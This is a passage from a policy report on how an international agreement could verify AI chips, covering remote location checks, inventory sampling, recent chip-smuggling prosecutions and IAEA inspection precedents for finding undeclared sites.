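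Inspectors have to give short notice because a cheating owner needs to retrieve only the chips they ask for. If 1 per cent of a million chips are in a secret data centre, a sample of 300 will include about three of them. With a week's notice, the owner could fly those three back and leave the other 9,997 running. Video calls allow shorter notice, especially if the auditor directs the camera, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could stage the scene or generate the video with AI.

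The chips' identities also have to be genuine, or an owner could show the same chip twice under different numbers. The list has to be complete too, because three hundred successful checks would reveal nothing about unregistered, smuggled chips. Sampling therefore depends on the accuracy of the opening inventory and the factory count.

Sampling will also turn up honest mistakes. If one record in a thousand contains such a mistake, 300 checks have about a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 18,600 checks will find about 19. A missing chip should therefore lead to a larger sample and questions for the owner before anyone makes an accusation.

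### Locating a chip by timing its reply

A signal can check a chip's location with almost no notice. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back,

greatest possible distance = ½ × 300 km × reply time in milliseconds

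If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make it look further away but can't make it look closer. With several landmark servers, inspectors can draw a circle around each, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

In practice the circles are larger than they need to be. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in air, cables rarely run straight, and networks add delays. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applied the method to a cloud GPU (an AI chip that customers rent over the internet), using ordinary network probes. Networks give these low priority and may send them by indirect routes, which enlarges the circles further. One of the 169 probes that responded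 gave an impossibly short time for its supposed distance because its operator had listed the wrong location. Software could discard one bad result that disagreed with the others, but a treaty inspectorate should confirm where its landmark servers are.

This is precise enough for many export-control cases, where the question is which country a chip is in. An agreement between the United States and China would often require knowing which building it is in. If a Chinese company moved 10,000 registered chips to a secret building across town, measurements from a landmark server 500 km away would probably not reveal the move. Putting a server inside the declared data centre would help, but an error of one millisecond in estimating how long the chip takes to prepare its reply would change the calculated distance by 150 km.

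Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is very cheap for a system that could check every connected chip several times a day. But the network can't reach chips that are switched off, in transit or still in a warehouse, so inspectors would need to check those physically and through paperwork. They would also have to inspect data centres that security rules keep off the internet.

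### What a stolen key would do

The signed reply proves only that something with the chip's key is nearby, not that the chip itself is. An owner who extracted the key could load it onto an ordinary computer in the declared data centre and take the chip elsewhere. The computer would reply on time, so the inspectors' map would still show the chip in its rack.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its security features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Laboratory tools such as focused ion beams and laser microscopes might extract a key. Ansari thinks a state could do this to a few chips, but that doing it to thousands would be uneconomical. That would be reassuring under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, where a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of keys, but less so under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, where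 325 might be enough. Ansari worries more about tampering with the chips' design or manufacture, which could compromise a whole production run at once.

Physical checks are a good defence against decoys. According to Shavit, most attacks on a chip's hardware leave damage that an inspector could find. If an inspector asked to see one of the relocated chips, its owner would have to produce a damaged chip or none. The remote check can therefore cover every connected chip, while visits to a random sample limit how many decoys an owner can use without much risk of being caught.

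Tee and Happel tried to identify chips without keys. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, so they wrote a program in which different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter. The order in which they finish varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. Inspectors would record fingerprints before a chip is sold and request them again later. Each request includes a new number that changes the race, so an owner can't reuse an old answer.

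They tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200s rented from a cloud company, running it ten times on each chip for each of two starting numbers. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100 per cent. Telling millions of chips apart would be harder, and the researchers don't yet know whether the fingerprints change as chips age, travel or get hotter.

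The program takes about 2.9 seconds, which is long compared with the signals it is meant to protect. If an owner could run it just 1 per cent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide a move of about 2,900 km when signals travel by optical fibre, more than the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong. Fingerprints might therefore be more useful to an inspector beside the server, who wants to know which chip is inside and doesn't need the timing.

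### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has software, Fleet Intelligence, that can help locate its chips. It announced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their own chips across several data centres. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes it as free and open source, with cryptographic checks on whether a chip is intact. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses communication delays and data from the servers to check whether chips are where they should be.

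On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It also promised to continue its own checks at customers' sites. At the time, Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B300s, that would be little more than 1 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025.

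The requirement shows that tracking software can run on a large number of chips in commercial use, but it is much weaker evidence that the software would work against a dishonest state. Nvidia designed the software for customers who want to prove where their chips are. A customer who had sold some chips could leave the software off them and claim they had broken. To catch this, someone with a complete list of the customer's chips would have to ask about the ones that weren't reporting.

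### Objections to tracking

Chip owners have security reasons to dislike any reporting function, since it might give hackers a way in or help an enemy find a military data centre. A basic location check limits these risks because the chip needs to send only a signed number, which reveals its rough distance from a server and nothing about what it is computing. A state could still refuse to connect its most sensitive sites, but it would then have to accept more visits from inspectors.

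Cost is a bigger problem for visits than for signals. BIS already struggles to carry out its current checks, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million the US administration requested for the agency for 2027 would be enough. They suggest giving some of the work to exporters and independent auditors, though the United States doesn't yet have a system to accredit such auditors. Delays can also be a problem. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that honest buyers there now face "an entirely new layer of compliance" under recent American export rules, but added that his company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

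China mainly worries that a tracking function could hide a back door. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The fear is reasonable, because some proposals go beyond tracking. Ansari describes "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location nobody could verify. A state that relied on foreign chips might then lose its data centres in a political dispute, whereas the IAEA, as Ansari points out, can't switch off a nuclear plant remotely.

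An agreement could address part of this worry by requiring tracking software that both sides could read and that had no command to slow or stop a chip. If a chip failed to reply, inspectors would visit. China would still have to trust that its chips were running the published software and that the hardware had no hidden functions, so its engineers would want to take some chips apart.

China would also need to trust Nvidia about chips in the United States, because, as Shavit mentions, a chipmaker could secretly help an owner cheat. Nvidia makes the keys for its own chips, so it could give an American company duplicate keys to run on decoys, and Huawei could do the same for a Chinese company. Each side would therefore want the right to inspect some of the other's chips in person, whatever the signals showed.

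### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of tracking for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent smuggling to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, exported AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has diverted them (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

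The term covers hardware, software and physical measures, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements from companies and signals that reveal a chip's location. These differ greatly in strength. A company's statement is only a promise and wouldn't reassure a rival government.

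Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner who knows the date can return the chips beforehand. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic mechanism. Under the revised one, Commerce could take two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, and it would no longer have to require them at all. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. That record might be the most useful part of the bill for a future treaty, because it would be the start of a registry.

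The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's view. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said of the technical requirements, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about it. Nvidia's decision later that month to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable, at least for basic tracking.

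Supporters tried to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill, along with two others on chip exports. Beijing objected in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The text of the defence bill, released on 8 December 2026, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, which appear to be a version of the Chip Security Act (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill was not yet law, but the House could vote on it that week.

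Even in its strongest form, the Act would cover only some of the chips that a treaty would need to cover. It applies to chips that are sent to foreign countries or transferred there, but most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. China would be very unlikely to accept an agreement that tracked its chips but not those in the United States. The same software could run on chips in the United States, but Congress would have to pass a different law.

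### What works on chips already sold

Methods that need no new hardware can start with existing chips. Ansari, writing in April 2026, considered physical inspection ready to use and expected registries and software-based location checks in the near term. Stronger mechanisms built into the chip would take much longer. These mechanisms, such as tamper-resistant counters that record how much computation a chip has done, would help inspectors check what declared chips are doing as well as where they are. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. On that estimate, if work began in April 2026, enough new chips would be in use sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

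| Check | When it could start | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers, visits, seals and cameras | Now | Yes, once inspectors know where they are |
| Timed signals signed with a key | Soon | Only models with a suitable key, such as the H100 |
| Hardware fingerprints | After more testing | Probably, once inspectors have recorded them |
| Secure processor added beside the chip | After up to two years of design and testing | Yes, if the owner lets someone install it |
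| Counters and stronger security inside the chip | Late 2031 to 2034 | No |

The added processor may be a quicker option. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. It would sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. Owners of expensive chips may object to that, and early versions would probably be less secure. Fitting it to millions of chips would also take a lot of labour, so an agreement might start with the largest data centres.

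Millions of older chips without the new hardware might still work, and they could be enough for a cheat even if growing sales soon make them a small share of the total. Shavit recognised in 2023 that chips governments could neither find nor upgrade would limit how small a training run his system could reliably detect. Inspectors would have to rely on visits and paperwork to check the older chips for years.

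## What smuggling cases show about false records and inspections

American export officers rely on visits and paperwork to track AI chips, and smugglers have found ways to deceive them. Anyone hiding chips from treaty inspectors could copy these methods. Most of the evidence comes from criminal charges and press reports that no court has tested, although at least one smuggler has pleaded guilty.

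### Supermicro's dummy servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men in *United States v. Liaw*. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the server maker Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they got a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

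The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If these servers had the same mix of chips as the rest, Epoch AI's estimate for the whole purchase implies that they held about 29,000 H100e, enough for almost nine 90-day training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

To get the orders approved, the men allegedly gave Supermicro false documents naming the buyer as the end user. When Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025, its auditors visited a rented warehouse containing dummy servers, which were nonworking replicas. Prosecutors say the men used thousands of these dummies in the scheme.

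Some of the same dummies were in a warehouse again when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this work, which the Justice Department describes as an attempt to pass the inspection. The department doesn't say whether the attempt succeeded or what first made investigators suspicious.

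The servers left in mid-May. If the buyers in China had installed them immediately, a 90-day training run would have been finished or nearly finished by the time of an audit in August, even an honest one.

A much cruder check, such as an inspector asking the buyer where it planned to run the servers, might have raised questions earlier. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a Bangkok firm called OBON received at least about $2.5 billion worth of them. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

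The indictment of 8 December 2026 added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao. Prosecutors allege that he paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Liaw is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are at large. Police arrested Sun in March, but the U.S. Department of Justice did not list him among the three defendants in December.

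If the charges are true, one of Supermicro's founders worked against the company's compliance staff. Treaty inspectors who relied on manufacturers to audit their customers could face the same problem.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Bloomberg (2026) reports that the company became an official Nvidia partner within four days and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed rents computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald explains that this is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Megaspeed therefore had a lawful reason to buy many chips. A location check would find the rented chips where they should be, even though their users were in China.

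Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them, so about 50,000 (37 per cent) were missing.

Nvidia's public statements were more reassuring. According to the Thai newspaper Thairath, Nvidia replied that several inspections had accounted for all the chips on site and that it had found no evidence of diversion. In October 2026 Nvidia said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many chips the warehouses held. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, has said that Nvidia "counted every one".

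The missing chips may have been in storage, since new chips often wait to be installed. But 50,000 chips would have been worth roughly $1.7 billion at the average price of Megaspeed's imports, which is a lot of hardware for a rental company to leave unused. Grunewald also notes that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

Indonesian police searched premises used by Megaspeed's local subsidiary for AI chips in early 2026, at the FBI's request. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reports that they found no AI chips, but did find server racks that nobody seemed to have unpacked. According to the article's source, a single unnamed official, most of Megaspeed's hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly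 by private jet.

Malaysia's trade ministry says it never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, and that it is working with customs officers to find out whether the companies re-exported any chips they had imported (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). Malaysia had announced in July 2025 that exporters of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit and would have to give 30 days' notice (Fortune, 2025). The permit rule helps with honest exporters, but smugglers are unlikely to apply for permits.

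Megaspeed denies smuggling. It says it cooperated with American inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count is a good idea, but this one began about a year after Nvidia's audit, and Megaspeed is paying for it. The count would be more convincing if an outside inspector chose which chips to test and checked them against Nvidia's serial numbers.

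Megaspeed's contracts would be poor evidence by themselves. Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals in 2024 and 2025, many involving Alibaba's Singapore unit. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that the deals include about $300 million in cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. Such agreements can be ordinary, but an auditor who accepted one as proof that the chips were in use would be relying on one part of the company to confirm another part's claims.

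### Nvidia in November 2026

Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether the company had helped China evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion, but he later told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and he planned to say in his opening statement that it had not knowingly sold to companies that diverted its chips (CBS News, 2026, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*). One Republican senator has demanded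 the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which could help test that defence (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

The December indictment does not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part in the scheme (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). There is also no public evidence that Nvidia falsified its sales records, so treaty inspectors could still use them to check how many chips it had sold.

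Nvidia knows much less about where its chips ended up. It sells most of its data-centre chips through intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Jensen Huang told the Senate that the leaks probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". Even if Nvidia's records of its own customers were accurate, they could be of little help in finding the leaked chips.

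*Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (IANS, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in 2025, after the company seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxed equipment. Bloomberg nevertheless found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia hardware after the ban, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would be about 23,000 chips at the average price of its reported imports, or fewer if it bought newer, more expensive ones. If other companies supplied these chips, Nvidia's ledger could accurately show no sales to Megaspeed after the ban.

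Nvidia also had reasons to believe its customer. Megaspeed was buying billions of dollars of its hardware, and Jensen Huang testified that he continued his relationship with Alice Huang even after Nvidia had stopped shipments. Inspectors should therefore check a supplier's statement that it has found all the chips, even if its sales records are good.

### Smaller cases and a guilty plea

In a Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to his part in a scheme to smuggle H100s and H200s to China. The group allegedly falsified documents and relabeled the hardware. The Wire China reports that two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty and were to face a jury. The group sought about 7,000 chips. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee puts its exports and attempted exports at $160 million, which works out to about $23,000 a chip.

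The Wire China calls the number of chips relatively small, because leading AI companies train models on hundreds of thousands of them. Whether the number is small for a treaty depends on the treaty's limit on training compute. Seven thousand H100s could complete two 90-day training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than twenty of 10²⁴.

Prosecutors in Taiwan have brought charges over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. If each server holds eight, that is 1,040 chips, or about 2,400 H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* appears to concern the same case. If so, a smuggler may have had help inside Nvidia as well as Supermicro. An inspectorate would then need to ask who at a company could alter its records.

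Singapore's cases concern falsely declared end users. In 2025 the country charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. In November 2026 it charged a Chinese national over purchases of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Grunewald adds that the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Official partner status evidently did not establish that a company was trustworthy.

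A press report about DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, describes a method that would be harder to catch. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that companies installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in data centres in countries where their sale was legal, and that workers dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China after server makers had inspected and approved it (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). Nvidia said it had no concrete evidence of this but would investigate (Chang, *Nvidia says no concrete evidence yet in alleged DeepSeek GPU smuggling case*). If the account is right, the inspectors saw genuine, working chips in a genuine data centre but did not return to check that the chips were still there.

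Some chips have been discovered because their owners sought financing. Chinese financing documents indicate that someone used a system of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. Gigabyte, which made the system, then traced it to a customer in Malaysia, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). Financing filings also describe Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

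Lenders want proof that their collateral exists, so loan documents may identify chips that appear in no customs record. An agreement could let inspectors ask banks and leasing companies for these documents when checking the opening inventory. Gigabyte's discovery is also encouraging for a registry, because it shows that a manufacturer's sales records can sometimes connect a smuggled machine to the customer who bought it.

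### What a registry or a random check would have caught

The table shows how these deceptions would fare against a chip registry and a random check in which each chosen chip must sign a reply with its key.

| Deception | Alleged example | Registry by itself | Random check of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy servers with copied serial numbers | Supermicro | Would miss it, since the buyer would confirm delivery | Would catch it, since a dummy cannot reply |
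| More chips imported than installed | Megaspeed | Would raise questions if owners had to name a building | Would catch it if inspectors could open every box |
| False end user | Singapore | Might catch it if the named user had to confirm | Would catch it if the chips had left |
| False papers and labels | Houston | Might catch it when no legitimate buyer reported the chips | Would catch it once the owner had to produce them |
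| Genuine chips moved after inspection | DeepSeek | Would miss it if the owner reported no move | Would catch it only on a later visit |

A registry is least useful when the seller and the buyer conspire. In the Supermicro case, people on both sides of the sale allegedly told the same lie, and the servers did reach the buyer before going to China. A registry would still have given inspectors a list of chips that the buyer had to show them.

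Inspectors would not have needed to test many servers. If only one in ten had been a dummy, about 30 random tests would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At Megaspeed, ten chips drawn at random from the full list of imports would have had a 99 per cent chance of including one that Nvidia's auditors could not find. The missing shares were so large that detection depended on whether the inspector could choose the chips and switch them on, much more than on the accuracy of the statistics.

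A surprise visit would have had limited value, because dummy servers kept in a warehouse are in place whenever inspectors arrive. The hair dryer was used only to correct the stickers. Switching on a server would have exposed the fraud even with a month's notice, provided that the owner could not fetch the real one in time. A warehouse may lack the power for large servers, so inspectors should be able to take a few to a test bench.

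Nvidia and Megaspeed also disagreed about sealed boxes. A seller that finds a sealed box while auditing a customer can complain or stop selling to that customer. A treaty should let inspectors open the box, or count every chip supposedly inside as missing until they can.

Audits happen after delivery, and prosecutors say that $510 million of servers left for China over about three weeks. Monthly checks could have revealed the loss in time to limit it, and the risk of discovery might have deterred some smugglers, but neither would have stopped the first shipments. Christopher Tang, a professor at UCLA, is therefore too optimistic when he argues in IndustryWeek's *Nvidia’s Reckoning Exposes the Blind Spots of Global Supply Chains* (2026) that better tracing, shared data and enforceable audits would have prevented the Megaspeed diversion altogether.

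### An overstretched enforcement agency

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspected Megaspeed long before the press did. American authorities began investigating in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's records on the company late that year. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that BIS requested a much broader set in May 2025. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that officials made an in-person check in Singapore with local police in June. The indictment that mentions Megaspeed followed about 18 months later, enough time for a secret project to have completed six 90-day training runs.

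A lack of resources may not have been the only cause of the delay. According to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026), the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's investigation stopped after Nvidia's top lawyer intervened. The lawyer contacted the investigators in August 2025, and the case later moved to the Justice Department, which had requested it. Most of this account comes from unnamed officials. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

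BIS has few people for the job. In 2024 it had a budget of about $190 million and between 500 and 600 staff, who handle licences and enforcement for goods ranging from machine tools to chemicals. They make more than a thousand end-use checks a year, in which an officer visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there. CNAS researchers have pointed out that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Even the $450 million requested for 2027 is less than a tenth of the value of Megaspeed's reported imports.

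The IAEA spends roughly as much on safeguards as BIS had in its 2024 budget, but it spends that money on one narrow subject. Its inspectors make about 3,000 visits a year, mostly to sites that states have declared. They know before they arrive what should be in each building, while BIS officers usually have no list to check against.

The difference in access matters more than the difference in money. IAEA inspectors enter under an agreement that the state has signed, and a refusal goes to the agency's board and possibly the UN Security Council. BIS officers abroad depend on the host government's cooperation, and that government may have no law of its own against the sale. A treaty inspectorate with BIS's budget, a complete list of chips and the IAEA's right of entry could probably have settled the question of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips within weeks.

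### How far smugglers resemble a treaty breaker

All of these cases concern private traders evading one country's rules, while a treaty breaker would be a state. The traders left evidence because they had to place orders, borrow money, rent warehouses and message customers, any of which could expose them. A government could pay for a secret data centre from its own budget and guard it with its own soldiers, and it would not need to look for buyers.

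A state could also falsify records that smugglers have to work around. Megaspeed's gap is public because Bloomberg compared trade documents with what was known of its data centres. A government that controlled its customs service could change the import figures, and one that controlled a chip plant could make chips and leave them out of the accounts. If a government bought chips through a foreign company, the exporting country would still have its own record of the shipment.

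Traders and states cannot always be clearly separated. The New York Times reported on 8 December 2026, citing American intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had been in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. Contact alone does not prove that Chinese officials directed any smuggling, but if they helped to obtain chips, these cases are partly evidence of what a state can do through intermediaries.

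The sample is also biased, though in a direction that is hard to judge. Investigators are more likely to catch careless smugglers, such as one who prepares fake servers in front of a surveillance camera, and these are easier for inspectors to detect than careful ones. But the public seldom hears about buyers who gave up after an inspector asked to see the chips. The cases are good evidence that smugglers have tried particular frauds, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often inspections fail.

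A treaty would also give the countries involved new obligations. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand gain little from enforcing American rules against companies that invest in their data centres. If they joined an agreement that counted everyone's chips, a missing shipment would break their own promise, and they would have to help find it. The state suspected of hiding chips would have to admit inspectors. It could still turn them away from a particular building, as North Korea did in 1993, but the refusal would be public and the other parties could respond.

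## Looking for data centres that were never declared

Inspectors can't ask to enter a data centre they don't know exists, so the state never has to turn them away. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq had the same problem with undeclared sites.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Until 1991, IAEA inspectors went to Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year to check its reactor fuel. In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, Thorne (1992), who led one of the inspection teams after the Gulf War, reports that the buildings checked on those visits covered little more than a quarter of the site. The IAEA's standard agreement aimed to detect the diversion of material from peaceful work and relied mainly on accounting for that material, so a state whose declared fuel was all in place would pass.

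Iraq's weapons programme used uranium that was not in the accounts. NTI, an American group that studies weapons of mass destruction, reports that in 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build an enrichment plant at Tarmiya. The plant was big enough to make 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, or about one significant quantity every two years.

After the war, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider inspection rights. The first team reached Tarmiya in May 1991 and noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. Iraq had said that the site made transformers, but a transformer factory would not have needed either. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors had left, and these turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium.

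Inspectors tracked the magnets to a military camp, but the guards kept them out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The inspectors arrived at the next camp unannounced. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. In July Iraq admitted enriching uranium and having almost 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported.

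Thorne's account suggests that each method would have failed by itself. The electricity supply raised a question that needed other evidence to answer, and experts still had to identify the discs shown in the photographs. The inspectors were also backed by sanctions and a recent military defeat, which an AI inspectorate could not count on.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which a state can sign on top of its older agreement. The IAEA's board approved the model text in May 1997. Baker describes what it added:

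- **Wider declarations.** States also report mines, other buildings on nuclear sites, closed plants, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material.
- **Short-notice access.** Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice.
- **Sampling almost anywhere.** Inspectors can take swabs at any location in the country to look for nuclear particles. A state that can't admit them must try to satisfy them in another way, such as by offering a place next door.

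The protocol lets inspectors follow up a suspicion, but they still need to know where to look. Baker found that the IAEA's leads on secret sites come mainly from national intelligence agencies. Informants also provide leads. In 2002 an Iranian dissident organisation revealed the nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*.

Baker knew of no state that had tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while the protocol was in force there, although inspectors detected other undeclared nuclear work in Iran. However, the IAEA is slow to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear work. For 2021, it was still evaluating this in 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force. States can also stop cooperating. The IAEA (2023) recorded that Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021, while inspectors were still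 investigating sites it had never declared.

An AI agreement could copy the wider declarations by asking states to list server factories, repair shops and large data centres without AI chips. Short-notice access would also carry over, and six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some form of it. Swabs would not help, because chips leave no residue. With 24 hours' notice, an owner might drive away 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, but would have much more trouble removing the cooling plant and electrical equipment. Inspectors could then ask why an empty building needed so much power, as the team at Tarmiya did.

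### Signs of a hidden data centre

Two of the eight proposals include no method for finding hidden sites. The other six use signs from this table, some of which take more help from the suspected state to detect than others.

| Sign | Where to look for it | What the inspected state has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling units, generators and substations | Satellite images | Nothing |
| The same equipment in more detail | Aircraft and drones | Flights over its territory |
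| Heavy, constant use of electricity | Power companies' records | Access to the records |
| Construction | Satellite images, building and air-quality permits | Nothing for images; access to permits if it doesn't publish them |
| Purchases | Records of sellers, customs officers and lenders | Nothing if these are abroad |
| Staff | Interviews and employment records | Access to people and records |
| Informants | Whistleblower programmes, foreign intelligence | A safe way to report; nothing for intelligence |
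| Noise and vibration | Sensors near the building | Usually permission to place them |

Satellite imagery is the most developed of these methods. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers look for cooling equipment with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. The number and size of the fans also give an estimate of the site's power. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Images can also suggest whether a building is in use. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* covers a site with about 88,000 H100e, and infers from the coloured marks that moving fans leave in the picture that one building is running.

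On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had found data centres with 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. That is much more than the 15 per cent that Koopmanschap and Barten cited in July. But most of the data centres' owners weren't hiding them. Researchers usually started with a company announcement, news report or permit, then confirmed the site with satellite images. The results are therefore stronger evidence that inspectors could check declared data centres by satellite than that they could find secret ones.

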